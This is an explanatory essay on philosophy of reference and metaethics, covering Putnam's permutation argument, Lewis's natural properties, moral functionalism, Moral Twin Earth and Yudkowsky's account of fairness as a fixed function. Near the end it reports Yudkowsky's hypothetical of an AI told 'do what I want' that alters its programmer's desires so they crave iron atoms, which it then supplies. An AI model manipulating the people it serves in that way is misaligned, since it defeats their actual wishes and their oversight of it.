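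Putnam's permutation argument applies this kind of relabelling to a whole language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with three true sentences about sprinters: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not Jamaican. A four-year-old called Maddy thinks "Bolt" means Gatlin, "Powell" means Bolt, and "Gatlin" means Powell. She also thinks "Jamaican" describes the runners in the outside and middle lanes, who happen to be Gatlin and Bolt. All three sentences are true on her interpretation, so she and her aunt could agree about them without noticing her mistake.

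The general method uses the pairing from the previous section, except that both partners are now things in the world. Each word is reinterpreted to apply to the partners of whatever it applied to before. A simple sentence such as "Bolt is Jamaican" is then true exactly when it was originally. The same goes for sentences built with "not", "and", "all" and "some", so every sentence in the language keeps its truth-value. If there are as many cats as cherries, "cat" can mean cherries, provided the other words change to match. In 1981 Putnam extended the method to sentences about what would be true in other possible circumstances, so checking those sentences does not reveal the reinterpretation either.

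Putnam's reinterpretation requires no symmetry, unlike the exchange of i and −i. Padoa's test checks whether the new term's interpretation can vary while those of the old terms stay fixed, whereas Putnam lets the interpretation of every term vary at once. Even a categorical theory with a name for every object therefore has such reinterpretations. Lewis remarks that the argument needs hardly any logic, only a consistent theory and enough objects. He also notes that the mathematician M. H. A. Newman made a similar argument against Russell in 1928.

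Lewis thinks one of Putnam's premises must be wrong, because he finds the conclusion, that a theory passing every test cannot be false, incredible. He blames what he calls *global descriptivism*, which extends the detective's method to every word in the language. The correct interpretation is then whichever one makes our total theory true, and almost any world has countless such interpretations. The meanings of the old words limited the candidates for Jack the Ripper, but global descriptivism treats every word as new, so nothing limits the candidates. Introducing a single term by description is therefore safe as long as something other than description ties the old vocabulary to the world.

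Lewis also explains why people are tempted to dismiss any such tie as "just more theory", as Putnam does. They assume that words refer to things only because speakers intend or decide that they should, which would make the tie one more thing that speakers say or think. Lewis rejects this assumption, writing that "Referring isn't just something we do." In his view, what people say and think settles neither what their words refer to nor how reference is determined.

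*The metalinguistic perspective in mathematics* objects that anyone presenting the permutation argument has to use language to talk about cats, cherries and the relation between words and things. If that language can be reinterpreted in the same way, the argument shows at most that one language can be translated into another in several ways. Putnam can fairly reply that he assumes determinate reference only to derive an absurdity from it.

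*The Price of Inscrutability* examines the consequences of accepting the conclusion. Similar permutations would let a word's reference change arbitrarily from one moment to the next. But the argument "All cats are mammals; Tib is a cat; therefore Tib is a mammal" relies on "cat" meaning the same thing in both premises. If nothing ensured this, the argument's valid form would be no reason to trust its conclusion.

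### Causal contact

In the previous section, the realist replied that dealings with cats tie the word "cat" to them. Putnam himself and the American philosopher Saul Kripke had developed similar accounts for words such as "gold", "water" and "tiger". The philosopher Ian Hacking explains that both took the meaning of such a word to come from the things it refers to, not from a description of them. On this view, a community can be wrong about most of the properties of gold and still be talking about gold. Hacking adds that Putnam later rejected the label "causal theory of reference" and preferred "historical" or "collective".

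The main difficulty is saying which causal chain ties a word to the thing meant. A course handout, *Putnam's paradox* (2025), observes that a person may be able to talk about horses because they have met some, or because they rely on an expert who has, and asks what guarantees that the chain is the right one. Even when someone says "horse" while looking at one, the word has several causes. The speaker is also looking at a mammal and at the left side of a horse, and is receiving light from its coat. Explaining that the word means the whole animal, and only animals of that species, requires more words, which must also be tied to what they mean.

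Lewis thinks causal accounts often work but not always, and he prefers to put the causal connection into the description. Someone who can't tell a beech from an elm can still mean beeches by "beech" if they understand it as "the kind of tree that is the source of the word 'beech' in my speech". This is a convenient way to add a word to a vocabulary that people already understand, but because it is still a description, it can't fix what the rest of the vocabulary refers to. No causal account explains how "27" refers to a number.

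### Natural properties

Lewis looks for the missing constraint in the things that words refer to. Most collections are arbitrary, like one made up of some cats, some cherries and the planet Neptune. A few have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis proposes that the more natural a property is, the more eligible it is to be a word's meaning. Philosophers now call this idea *reference magnetism*. The interpretation that makes "cat" mean cherries has to assign unnatural meanings somewhere, because most ways of pairing up objects make other words stand for arbitrary collections.

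Naturalness is a matter of degree. Lewis ranks silver things above metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above "grue" things ("grue" is an invented word for what is green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise). The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. This seems to predict that the earliest words should have referred to charge, but people talked about sticks and cats for thousands of years before they knew of it. Lewis answers that the best interpretation of a language balances how natural the meanings are against how much of what people say comes out true. Interpreting talk about cats as talk about charge would make nearly all of it false. Being a cat can also be fairly natural, because it is connected to the fundamental properties by a chain of definitions that, though long, is far shorter than the chain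 for an arbitrary collection would be.

Putnam objected that Lewis's elite properties were "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis saw nothing wrong with sounding medieval, and replied that physicists claim to discover exactly such properties, so anyone who takes physics at face value already believes in them. The complaint that the balance has no definite terms seems harder to answer. Lewis admitted that the terms are vague and accepted some indeterminacy as a result. For example, he suspected that rabbits are at most slightly more eligible than undetached rabbit parts. The proposal also assumes that a cat-like property has a shorter definition in physical terms than its rivals do, but nobody has written out any of these definitions.

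If a description leaves several candidates for a term's meaning, the most natural one may not be the one intended. "Weekend" and "resident for tax purposes", for example, have boundaries that people drew for their own convenience. For numbers, naturalness offers little help in choosing between Ernie's sets and Johnny's, or between i and −i.

### Yudkowsky's two kinds of reference

At the end of *Logical Pinpointing*, Yudkowsky says we refer to physical things through causal links and to mathematical things through axioms. The sentence "There are four apples in the bowl" uses both, since causal links connect us to the apples and axioms define "four".

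This division means that nobody has to find a causal chain leading to 27 or write axioms that only real cats satisfy, both of which are impossible. It also explains why Benacerraf's problem is harmless in arithmetic, where the axioms are meant to fix only a structure, and Ernie's and Johnny's sets are equally good examples of it. But causal reference still needs a way to choose among the many causes of a word, and reference by axioms still relies on a fixed meaning for "all properties".

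Some disagreements would also be hard to understand if words got their meaning only from axioms. Yudkowsky's logician says that people who disagree about whether unicorns must be attracted to virgins are merely talking about different models, because there are no real unicorns for them to be right or wrong about. Likewise, two people who accepted different axioms for a word would be using different concepts, even if they thought they were arguing about one. But people who once argued about whether whales were fish held different beliefs about the same thing. Both sides had learned the word "whale" from the same animals, and examining those animals could show that one side was wrong.

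## Defining moral terms by their place in moral thinking

People could examine a whale to help settle whether it was a fish, but two people can know everything about a tax and still disagree about whether it is fair. Contact with examples therefore doesn't obviously explain what "fair" refers to. Some philosophers look instead at how moral words connect with one another, with ordinary facts and with action. The most developed account of this kind uses a method from Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) for defining the new words of a scientific theory.

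### Lewis's method

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical*, Lewis illustrates the method with another detective, who explains a crime by telling a story about X, Y and Z. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, we can work out from it who X, Y and Z are, although the detective never defined the letters.

For a theory, the steps are:

1. Write the whole theory as one sentence. Some of its words are new, and everyone already understands the rest.
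2. Replace each new word with a variable, and begin the sentence with "there are some things x, y and z such that". The result is the theory's *Ramsey sentence*, after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. It keeps the roles of the new words but not the words themselves.
3. Let each new word name whatever plays its role, provided that exactly one assignment of things to roles makes the theory true.

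The old words don't have to describe observations. Any word that people understood before the theory came along will do.

If no assignment works, Lewis holds that the new words name nothing, as with "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. But a near fit can be enough, as with Jack the Ripper, because we can treat the theory as a slightly weaker one that is true of whatever comes closest. Lewis and Carnap differ over theories that several assignments satisfy. Carnap let the words name the things in one of the assignments, without settling which. Lewis objects that any choice would be arbitrary, and concludes that here too the words name nothing. He means this as a claim about how people use theories, and suggests testing it by finding out whether they would call a theory false on learning that two assignments satisfied it.

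This standard is easier to meet than categoricity, which concerns every possible model. Lewis requires only that exactly one set of things in the actual world fits the theory when the old words keep their meaning. The detective succeeds if only one trio did what the story describes, even though another trio could have done it.

### Folk morality as a theory

In ethics, the theory consists of what ordinary people accept about right and wrong, which Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, call *folk morality*. They divide it into three kinds of clause:

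- *Input clauses* lead from ordinary descriptions to moral ones, as in "inflicting suffering is bad".
- *Internal role clauses* connect moral words with one another, as in "what is best is always permissible".
- *Output clauses* connect moral beliefs with behaviour. For example, people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

An act is then right if it has the property that plays the "right" role in this theory. "Good", "fair" and "blameworthy" get their meanings in the same way. The output clauses matter because a moral belief normally has some influence on what a person does. In *van Roojen Reviews Jackson and Pettit*, van Roojen (1995) writes that an earlier paper by Jackson and Pettit had two aims, to explain this connection and to explain what moral beliefs are about.

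Jackson and Pettit's main argument comes from the way people criticise ethical theories. Classical utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, counting everyone equally. Critics object that it would sometimes permit punishing an innocent person, which conflicts with an input clause. They also object that people may do less than the best when the best is very demanding, and that nobody could live by such a theory. These two objections concern internal role clauses and output clauses respectively. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians could answer every such objection, there would be nothing left to argue about, which is what we should expect if the clauses give moral words their meaning.

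But we should expect the same if the clauses were only our best evidence about rightness. Chemists who had accounted for everything people believe about gold would have little left to argue about, yet those beliefs don't define gold. Jackson and Pettit answer by asking what else could fix the meaning of moral words. They don't think intending to mean what other people mean is enough, because the intention can fail. Even when it succeeds, it ensures that speakers share a meaning but doesn't determine what that meaning is.

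### Three moral words and four platitudes

A small example shows what the method demands. Suppose that only three acts have ever taken place in a village. Ann found a purse and gave it back to its owner. Ben found a purse and kept it, knowing whose it was. Cal kept a coat that he wrongly believed was his own. The villagers use the words "right", "wrong" and "blameworthy", and they accept four *platitudes*, the usual name for such agreed truths:

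- Every act is either right or wrong, and no act is both.
- An act is blameworthy exactly when it is wrong and the person knew the facts.
- Keeping what belongs to somebody else is wrong.
- Giving something back to its owner is right.

Let each moral word name a collection of acts. The three acts can form eight collections, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 ways to assign collections to the three words. The platitude that every act is right or wrong but not both leaves 64, because the wrong acts must be all the acts that are not right. The platitude about blame leaves eight, because it fixes which acts are blameworthy given which are wrong. The platitude about keeping things puts Ben's and Cal's acts among the wrong ones, which leaves two assignments. The platitude about giving things back rules out one of these.

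| Assignment | Right | Wrong | Blameworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one that satisfies all four platitudes | Ann's act | Ben's and Cal's acts | Ben's act |
| Also possible without the platitude about giving things back | None | All three acts | Ann's and Ben's acts |
| Also possible without either platitude about property | Ben's and Cal's acts | Ann's act | Ann's act |

Suppose the villagers never adopted the platitude about giving things back. Two assignments then satisfy their theory, so by Lewis's 1970 rule none of their moral words names anything. This seems too harsh, since Ben's act is wrong and blameworthy on both assignments. Lewis's later view, that a name with two equally good candidates refers equally to both, handles the case better. On that view, the villagers can truly say that Ben did wrong, and only Ann's act is left undecided.

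Jackson and Pettit's formula counts an act as right if the act has *some* property that can play the "right" role in the theory, without requiring that only one property can. Given the villagers' three remaining platitudes, the formula makes Ann's act right because of one assignment and wrong because of the other, although the villagers accept that no act is both. The definition therefore needs Lewis's condition that exactly one assignment works.

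That condition is hard to meet. If Dee breaks a promise and no platitude covers promises, her act can count as right or wrong, which doubles the number of possible assignments. Ten undecided acts would leave 1,024. To narrow these to a single assignment, the villagers would need platitudes that settle every case, or some reason to disregard all the others.

Adding platitudes strengthens the theory, and Lewis observes that a stronger theory is less likely to be satisfied by several assignments but more likely to be satisfied by none. If the villagers also held that keeping what your children need to survive is right, and Ben's children were starving, Ben's act would have to be both right and wrong. No assignment would satisfy the theory, so "right", like "phlogiston", would refer to nothing.

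Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, makes a related objection to Jackson, whose definitions work only if exactly one set of properties fits the roles in folk morality. If folk morality is weak enough that something is sure to fit, more than one set may fit. Jackson and Pettit are willing to revise clauses that prove too strong, just as physicists who learned to split atoms stopped requiring atoms to be indivisible but still believed in them. Such revision helps when nothing fits folk morality perfectly, but it doesn't answer Williamson, because weakening a theory can only let in more candidates.

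### Swapping the roles

If the villagers accepted only the two platitudes that relate moral words to one another, eight assignments would remain. One of them swaps right and wrong, so that keeping other people's things is right, giving them back is wrong, and the honest Ann is to blame. The philosopher Michael Smith called this kind of difficulty the *permutation problem* in *The Moral Problem* (1994). For example, "Orange lies between red and yellow" stays true if "red" and "yellow" trade meanings, so a theory made up only of such statements would not determine which colour is red.

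Smith was sympathetic to the general approach. He later recalled that Lewis, Jackson and Pettit had all been his colleagues, and his own book analyses moral judgments through platitudes. In *Platitudes and opacity*, Eriksson and Francén (2024) describe these platitudes as constraints that any analysis of moral terms must capture. The permutation problem shows that an analysis could capture many of them and still fail to distinguish right from wrong.

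Jackson answers that folk morality does much more than relate moral words to one another. Its input clauses rule out the reversed reading in the village, because one of them is that keeping other people's property is wrong. Output clauses can also rule it out. On the reversed reading, "people are usually inclined to do what they believe is right" would become "people are usually inclined to do what they believe is keeping somebody else's property", which is false in an honest village. It would be true in a village of thieves, so an output clause alone does not reliably rule out the reversed reading.

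This answer works only if the ordinary words keep their meanings. Lewis had defended the same condition in science against the philosopher John Winnie, who in 1967 announced a proof that no scientific theory is true of just one set of things. Lewis accepted the proof but noticed that it lets old words such as "bigger than" change their application when they describe the things the new theory introduces, which he saw no reason to allow. Similarly, someone reversing right and wrong throughout folk morality would have to reinterpret "inclined to do" as "inclined to avoid", which Lewis's method doesn't permit.

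Folk morality therefore seems able to rule out a complete reversal. It is less able to rule out a rival that agrees with it about theft and cruelty but differs about euthanasia, where people disagree about the input clauses. Jackson responds by defining moral words by *mature* folk morality, the theory that people would reach after debate and critical reflection. Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, quotes Jackson's 1998 description of this theory as "the best we will do by way of making good sense" of our conflicting intuitions.

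Robinson doubts that Jackson's description, "mature folk morality", picks out one theory. Fundamental moral debate could last as long as the human race, so the definition may have to rely on what people *would* conclude if they had more time. But a debate can also end in a bogus consensus, for example because one side controls the schools. Jackson therefore has to appeal to how folk morality *should* develop, which requires an account of good moral reasoning that people today already accept, at least implicitly. If this account uses moral words, the definition is circular. Mature folk morality is also, like true arithmetic, a theory that nobody can write down. It may explain what makes a moral word refer to something, but it can't be used to write a specification today.

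Jackson and Pettit admit that reflection might lead to several consistent theories instead of one. Some moral disputes would then be merely verbal. They add that every account of moral language faces this possibility, because it is an empirical question whether two people mean the same thing by "right", or whether the Croatian "moralno dobro" means "morally good".

Robinson thinks this misses something about moral disputes. He imagines two people, Argle and Bargle, who seem to disagree about whether football players may punch the ball. Argle means Australian football and Bargle means soccer, so they don't really disagree. In another conversation, Argle says that assisted voluntary euthanasia is always wrong, because his concept of what is right treats human life as sacrosanct. Bargle says that it is often right, because his concept gives priority to well-being and autonomy. Their concepts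 differ here too, but it would be odd to tell them that they only seem to disagree. Robinson suggests that this is a kind of disagreement even though their statements don't contradict each other.

### Moral Twin Earth

In the 1970s Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O. Its inhabitants call the liquid "water", but Putnam argued that their word refers to a different substance. When an Earthling says "water is H₂O" and a Twin Earthling says "water is not H₂O", both are right about what they call water.

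Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, used a moral version of this example against the philosopher Richard Boyd, who holds that moral words refer to the natural properties that causally regulate people's use of them. Suppose that on Earth, the property that regulates "right" is a matter of good consequences. People on Moral Twin Earth also use "right" to decide what to do and to praise and blame each other, but the property that regulates their use is a matter of duties that rule out some acts however good the consequences are.

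Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing one. An Earthling says that this would be right, and a Twin Earthling says that it would not. On Boyd's theory, both may be speaking the truth about different properties, just as with water. Yet they seem to disagree about whether the surgeon may kill the patient. *Moral Kombat* spells out the logic with an example in which Sonya says that policies promoting gender inequality are wrong and Kano says that they are not. If they use "wrong" to refer to different properties, Sonya asserts one claim and Kano denies another, so they don't contradict each other.

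The Moral Twin Earth example was originally aimed at causal theories of reference. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, its central claim is that these theories may be plausible for names and natural kinds such as water, but not for moral words. Horgan and Timmons later applied the example to moral functionalism, where it creates a dilemma. Suppose the mature moralities of the two planets differ only in their input clauses about killing one person to save others. If the definitions include these clauses, the planets define "right" differently, so their inhabitants talk past each other. If the definitions omit them, two different properties can fit the definition of "right", so the word has no unique reference.

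Any attempt to specify a moral concept by listing its platitudes faces a serious difficulty. Every extra input clause rules out some unintended readings, but it also turns disagreement with anyone who rejects the clause into a difference of meaning.

A shared description of the role isn't enough to make the two planets' moral claims contradict each other. Visitors from two towns both understand "the mayor" to mean whoever is mayor of their own town. If one says the mayor is honest and the other says the mayor is not, they haven't contradicted each other, because they are talking about different people.

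### Whether the two planets really disagree

Some philosophers accept that Earthlings and Twin Earthlings don't contradict each other. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses critics who recommend that realists accept this too, despite the intuition that the two groups do contradict each other. An Earthling and a Twin Earthling who share a hospital would still be in conflict, since one wants the surgeon to operate and the other wants to prevent it. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell proposed in 2013 that such people are also arguing about how to use the word "right". These suggestions explain why the conversation feels like an argument. But they imply that the Earthling can't show that the Twin Earthling is mistaken in calling the operation "not right", and many realists wanted to say that one of them was mistaken.

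In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2016), Janice Dowell questions the intuition that the Twin Earthlings' "right" means what ours does. She argues that competence in English gives people some authority about what English words refer to in imaginary situations, but none about a foreign language that happens to use the same sounds, so the intuition is poor evidence. Jorn Sonderholm also argued in 2013 that the intuition is unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons replied to him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

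Dowell's objection weakens the argument about another planet, but the same problem arises in ordinary English with Argle and Bargle. Both are competent speakers who think they disagree about euthanasia. A theory of moral words still has to explain how they can mean the same thing by "right" when they accept such different input clauses.

### Naturalness and moral kinds

Another reply is that moral words on both planets refer to the same property because that property is a better candidate than its rivals. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord takes this approach in *Good on Twin Earth*, where he compares *moral kinds* with natural kinds such as gold. If moral words refer to moral kinds, people's particular beliefs don't determine what the words apply to, and people with very different moral views can still disagree about the same subject.

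Other versions use Lewis's idea that natural properties are more eligible to be meanings. Van Roojen argued in 2006 that eligibility can be relative to a field of study, so some properties can be especially eligible in ethics without being among the basic properties of physics. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson argued in 2016 that if one moral property is sufficiently natural, people on both planets can refer to it even though they use "wrong" differently. People on at least one planet would then be mistaken about some cases, so the disagreement would be real.

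This would also reduce the 1,024 assignments in the village, since most arbitrary collections of acts are very unnatural. But it works only if one moral property is more natural than its competitors, and nobody has established that one is. Producing good consequences and respecting duties are both fairly general properties that a person could describe without listing cases. The reply also allows the most natural property to be far from what people value. If that property permitted the surgeon to kill, people who object would be wrong about the meaning of their own word, and they might reasonably care more about the patient than about using the word correctly.

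### Reference through decisions

Perhaps "right" and "ought" refer to the same things on both planets because people use them in the same way when deciding what to do. Ralph Wedgwood developed this idea in *Conceptual Role Semantics for Moral Terms* (2001). The word "and" provides a model. From "A and B" we may infer A and infer B, and from A and B together we may infer "A and B". For these inferences never to lead from truth to falsehood, "A and B" must be true exactly when both parts are true, so the inferences fix the meaning of "and" completely.

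The corresponding rule for "ought" leads from a judgment to a decision: if you judge that you ought to do something, plan to do it. Wedgwood holds that "ought" refers to whatever makes following this rule correct. Earthlings and Twin Earthlings follow the same rule, so they mean the same thing by "ought" and can disagree about the surgeon. This account gets their apparent disagreement right without requiring them to accept the same input clauses.

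The comparison with "and" is limited, however, because inferences with "and" have to preserve truth, and a plan isn't true or false. We therefore need another standard for when a plan is correct. If correct plans are those that people ought to make, the definition of "ought" is circular. If they are those that serve a community's own aims, different aims may again give the word different meanings on the two planets. The rule also fits "ought", in the sense of what to do all things considered, better than it fits "fair" or "blameworthy", since someone can judge a deal unfair and still sensibly accept it.

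In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asks whether two words with the same role in deciding what to do must refer to the same property. If not, a community could have a word that guides its decisions exactly as "ought" guides ours but applies to different acts. We might then wonder whether to be guided by our word or theirs. Asking which word we *ought* to use wouldn't settle this, because they could ask the same question with their own "ought" and get a different answer.

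Naturalness wouldn't obviously settle the question either. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) considers Timothy Williamson's suggestion that one of two communities with different evaluative words may have the more natural predicates. The commentator accepts the suggestion but says the underlying problem is about what to do, not about truth or reference. Someone who knew exactly which acts were right in the Earthlings' sense and which were right in the Twin Earthlings' sense would still have to decide whether the surgeon should operate.

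## The claim that fairness and rightness are logical functions

Yudkowsky ended *Logical Pinpointing* by asking where anyone would find justice or mercy. He answers that words such as "fair" and "right" name functions. A function is a rule that gives one answer for each situation, as multiplication gives one number for each pair of numbers. On this account, someone who asks whether the surgeon should operate is asking what a particular function returns for that case.

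*Mixed Reference* (2012) leads up to this claim with an example of two piles of apples on a table, one of two apples and one of three. The sentence "The product of the two numbers is six" depends on both the apples and mathematics, as does "There are four apples in the bowl". It is true because the piles contain two and three apples, and two times three is six.

Yudkowsky assumes that every meaningful statement can eventually be expressed as a combination of physical facts and logic. He uses "logic" broadly, to include anything that axioms can pin down. When a reader asked why there should be exactly two ingredients, he answered that physics and logic are both "crisp" and that no proposed third ingredient has been. His position is closer to a prediction about how inquiry will turn out than to a proof.

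### Three people and a pie

In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), three people notice a pie at the same moment in a place nobody owns. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks a third each is fair, and Xannon thinks the fair division gives equal weight to everyone's ideas of fairness.

Yudkowsky sides with Yancy. Nobody worked for the pie, and the story gives no other reason for unequal shares. That reduces fairness to the procedure of dividing into equal parts, which gives each person a third when we apply it to three people and one pie.

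Zaire may complain that Yudkowsky wins only by defining "fair" to suit himself. Yudkowsky replies that he is only saying what the conversation is about, as mathematicians do with axioms for numbers. Xannon's definition doesn't say what the conversation is about, because "fair is what everyone thinks is fair" is no more informative than "fzeem is what everyone thinks is fzeem". Xannon's definition sounds sensible only because people already have equal division in mind.

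Suppose Zaire thinks it fair to get the whole pie, Yancy thinks an equal split is fair, and Xannon defines the fair division as the average of what all three think is fair. Xannon's answer is part of that average, so it must equal the average of the other two answers, which gives Zaire two-thirds of the pie and the others a sixth each. Xannon's definition is circular, but it gives a definite result here because Zaire's and Yancy's views are not. If all three adopted Xannon's definition, every division would satisfy it.

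Yancy's answer leaves open which function fairness is, because many functions return a third each for this pie. The table compares three of them. In the second case the three people again find the pie together, and in the third they are equally hungry.

| Function | All three find the pie, equally hungry | Zaire is twice as hungry as each of the others | Yancy did half the baking, the others a quarter each |
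|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | A third each | A third each | A third each |
| Shares in proportion to hunger | A third each | Half for Zaire, a quarter for each of the others | A third each |
| Shares in proportion to work | A third each | A third each | Half for Yancy, a quarter for each of the others |

Yudkowsky acknowledges that fairness gets more complicated when work and other considerations are reintroduced. The pie example illustrates what kind of thing fairness might be but doesn't single out one function.

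### From fairness to rightness

The argument about "right" begins with a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*, which asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Atheists often ask whether torture would be good if God commanded it. If no change in God's commands could make torture good, goodness does not come from God. Yudkowsky extends this argument to all physical changes. If somebody found a stone tablet inscribed with the moral law and recarved it to recommend killing babies, killing babies would still be wrong. He can think of no other physical change that would make it right. He concludes that rightness is a logical matter, because the mark of a logical truth is that nobody can imagine a coherent world in which it is false.

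Physical facts affect which acts are right. If a fourth person spots the pie at the same moment, the fair share becomes a quarter. Yudkowsky's premise is that such changes alter the function's inputs but not the function itself, just as removing an apple changes the product but not multiplication.

This is plausible, but it would be equally true of a function that nobody admires. If Zaire used the word "zair" for the division that gives everything to Zaire, no rearrangement of the universe could make equal shares zair. So the thought experiment supports the claim that people use "right" for something fixed, and not for whatever a god, a tablet or a person approves. It does not show which function they use, or whether they all use the same one. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says that someone who attaches the sound "fair" to a different function has said nothing false.

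The step from "not physical" to "logical" also assumes that everything is either physical or logical. Some philosophers believe in basic moral facts that neither physics nor logic can express. They would agree that recarving a tablet does not change what is right, so the thought experiment gives them no reason to change their minds.

### A function that nobody can write out

Yudkowsky described the function in more detail four years earlier, in *The Meaning of Right* (2008), where "right" stands for a "huge blob of a computation" that takes into account whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. It also includes the moral arguments that would change a person's mind if they heard them. People use this computation every day but can't write it down.

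He compares rightness to a property you might see without understanding it. Suppose your brain automatically marked every group of objects with its remainder after division by 5, so that 17 objects got the same mark as 2 objects. You might not know how to count, but you could still be right or wrong about a group's remainder, although the remainder is not an extra physical ingredient in the objects.

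In this essay, rightness is a function of one input, the situation. A two-input function would also take a person, and return whatever that person approves of. If someone slipped Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would become right for him under the two-input function, but it would stay wrong under the one-input function because "right" does not mean "what I want".

*Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) makes the same point with two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, one calculator works out 2 + 3, while the other works out what it will itself display, so anything it displays is correct. Yudkowsky warns that an AI with the goal "do what I want" would be like the second calculator. It could alter its programmer to crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supply it.

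If the function is fixed, a person can be wrong about right and wrong. But the philosopher Toby Ord asked in the comments where each person's function comes from. If a person's preferences change, did they mean something different by "should" before, or were they mistaken at one of the two times? This question is hard for Yudkowsky because he counts a change of mind after a good argument as learning and a change of mind after a pill as damage. He says that what counts as an argument is also part of the function. That is consistent, but it leaves people whose functions classify influences differently with no neutral way to settle who has learned and who has been damaged.

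### Why people would still ask whether it is right

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that, whatever definition of "good" somebody offers, we can still sensibly ask whether the things that meet it are good. Yudkowsky expects this question to seem sensible even when the definition is correct, because people's sense of rightness is about life, happiness, fairness and so on, and contains nothing about functions. People cannot observe the workings of their own brains, so they would not recognise a written description of them. Similarly, he says, an exact written description of what the visual system does when you see blue would not look blue.

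This seems a good explanation of why the question persists, but it means that doubt can't be used to test a proposed function. A reader would feel the same doubt about a correct function and an incorrect one, so the writer can't wait for a proposal that removes it. The writer can instead compare the function's outputs with people's own judgments, case by case.

The 2012 essay then considers Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky says that saving lives really is better than making paperclips, because "better" names a function that ranks lives above paperclips. Clippy doesn't act on this function, though it isn't mistaken about it, and no moral argument would change its behavior.

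The philosopher Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, accepts the verdict about the pie but objects to this step. He says that Yudkowsky has slipped in the assumption that life is better than paperclips, which neither logic nor physics supports. Pigliucci thinks the starting points of morality come from the biology of social animals, so he rejects Yudkowsky's claim that morality is logic "all the way down".

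One of Pigliucci's readers suggested that Yudkowsky would agree that biology explains why humans care about this function rather than Clippy's. That removes much of the disagreement. Evolution may also explain why people can add, but it doesn't make 2 + 3 = 5 a biological truth. Pigliucci is still right that we can't choose between Clippy's function and ours by logic alone.

### Three sources of disagreement

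If "fair" names a function, two people who disagree about a division may be doing so for any of these reasons:

- *One of them has reasoned badly from axioms they share.* Suppose the pie can keep only one of the three people alive. Somebody concludes that they should divide it equally anyway, although the axioms actually imply that they should draw lots.
- *One of them has a false belief about the world.* They may think that there are two pies, or that Zaire has no experiences and so doesn't matter.
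- *They attach different functions to the word.* In this case, Yudkowsky says, they don't disagree about a common subject. They want different things.

Better reasoning or better information can resolve the first two kinds of dispute. The philosopher Richard Chappell raised the third in an objection that Yudkowsky quotes in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008). In his example, Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. If Bob's statement is about his own norms, and those norms prohibit abortion, Sally has nothing to dispute, yet she and Bob plainly disagree. The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment raises the same difficulty for other theories.

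Yudkowsky answers that Bob has no direct access to what his own function returns, so he may be wrong about it, and this gives him and Sally something to argue about. This answer works well if they have the same function. If their functions differ, Sally might show Bob that he has misjudged his own, but neither of them would learn anything about hers.

Much therefore depends on how far people's functions overlap. *The Meaning of Right* describes two people in a moral argument as comparing estimates of what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. Yudkowsky hopes that most humans would nearly agree, because they share a psychology. He does not extend this hope to every human. In an earlier version of the pie story, one of the three is a psychopath who insists on the whole pie, and there may be nothing to do but tell him that fairness is a third each.

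The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature, because people disagree about which things are good and which are bad, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) recounts. Yudkowsky's list weakens that inference, since bad reasoning and false beliefs could explain a lot of disagreement. But it provides no evidence that people would agree if they corrected those errors. A reader of *By Which It May Be Judged* worried that human intuitions may already differ too much for humanity to have a shared function.

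### Order and mood

Sixteen days after the pie essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote for the same online forum, LessWrong, replied with *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012). Dai argues that in mathematics, people can check whether an argument is a proof, and once they have, they needn't worry that somebody will prove the opposite, as long as the axioms are consistent. Moral reasoning has no such check, and people constantly overturn one moral argument with another. For all we know, Dai writes, the same person could reach entirely different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order or in a different mood, so somebody thinking about fairness may be "taking a random walk".

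The order in which a person hears arguments could affect which ones they accept, and ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 different orders. Suppose three people find a pie, and one of them, Zaire, is twice as hungry as each of the others. Someone deciding how to divide it accepts each new argument unless it conflicts with one already accepted. They hear that nobody should get more of a found pie than anybody else, and also that food should go to people in proportion to their hunger. Zaire gets a third of the pie if they hear the argument for equal shares first, and half if they hear the argument about hunger first.

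One reader objected that moral arguments can be valid. For example, if all lying is wrong, and this would be a lie, then this would be wrong. Another said that when somebody asks about lying to a terrorist guard to protect nuclear launch codes, people tend to give up the premise that all lying is wrong. The argument is still valid, but people lack an agreed way of deciding when to keep a premise and when to drop it.

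Pigliucci replied to Dai that logic also includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where nobody expects a proof. He added that disagreement is weak evidence, since people also deny evolution. Both points are fair, but neither deals with order. The standard rule for updating probabilities gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in, so Dai's requirement is reasonable even where there are no proofs.

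When a reader said that even a smell in the air can change moral judgments, Pigliucci answered that it does but ought not to. He is surely right about smells, but it is less clear whether anger at an injustice distorts a judgment or improves it, and deciding which influences to exclude already takes moral reasoning.

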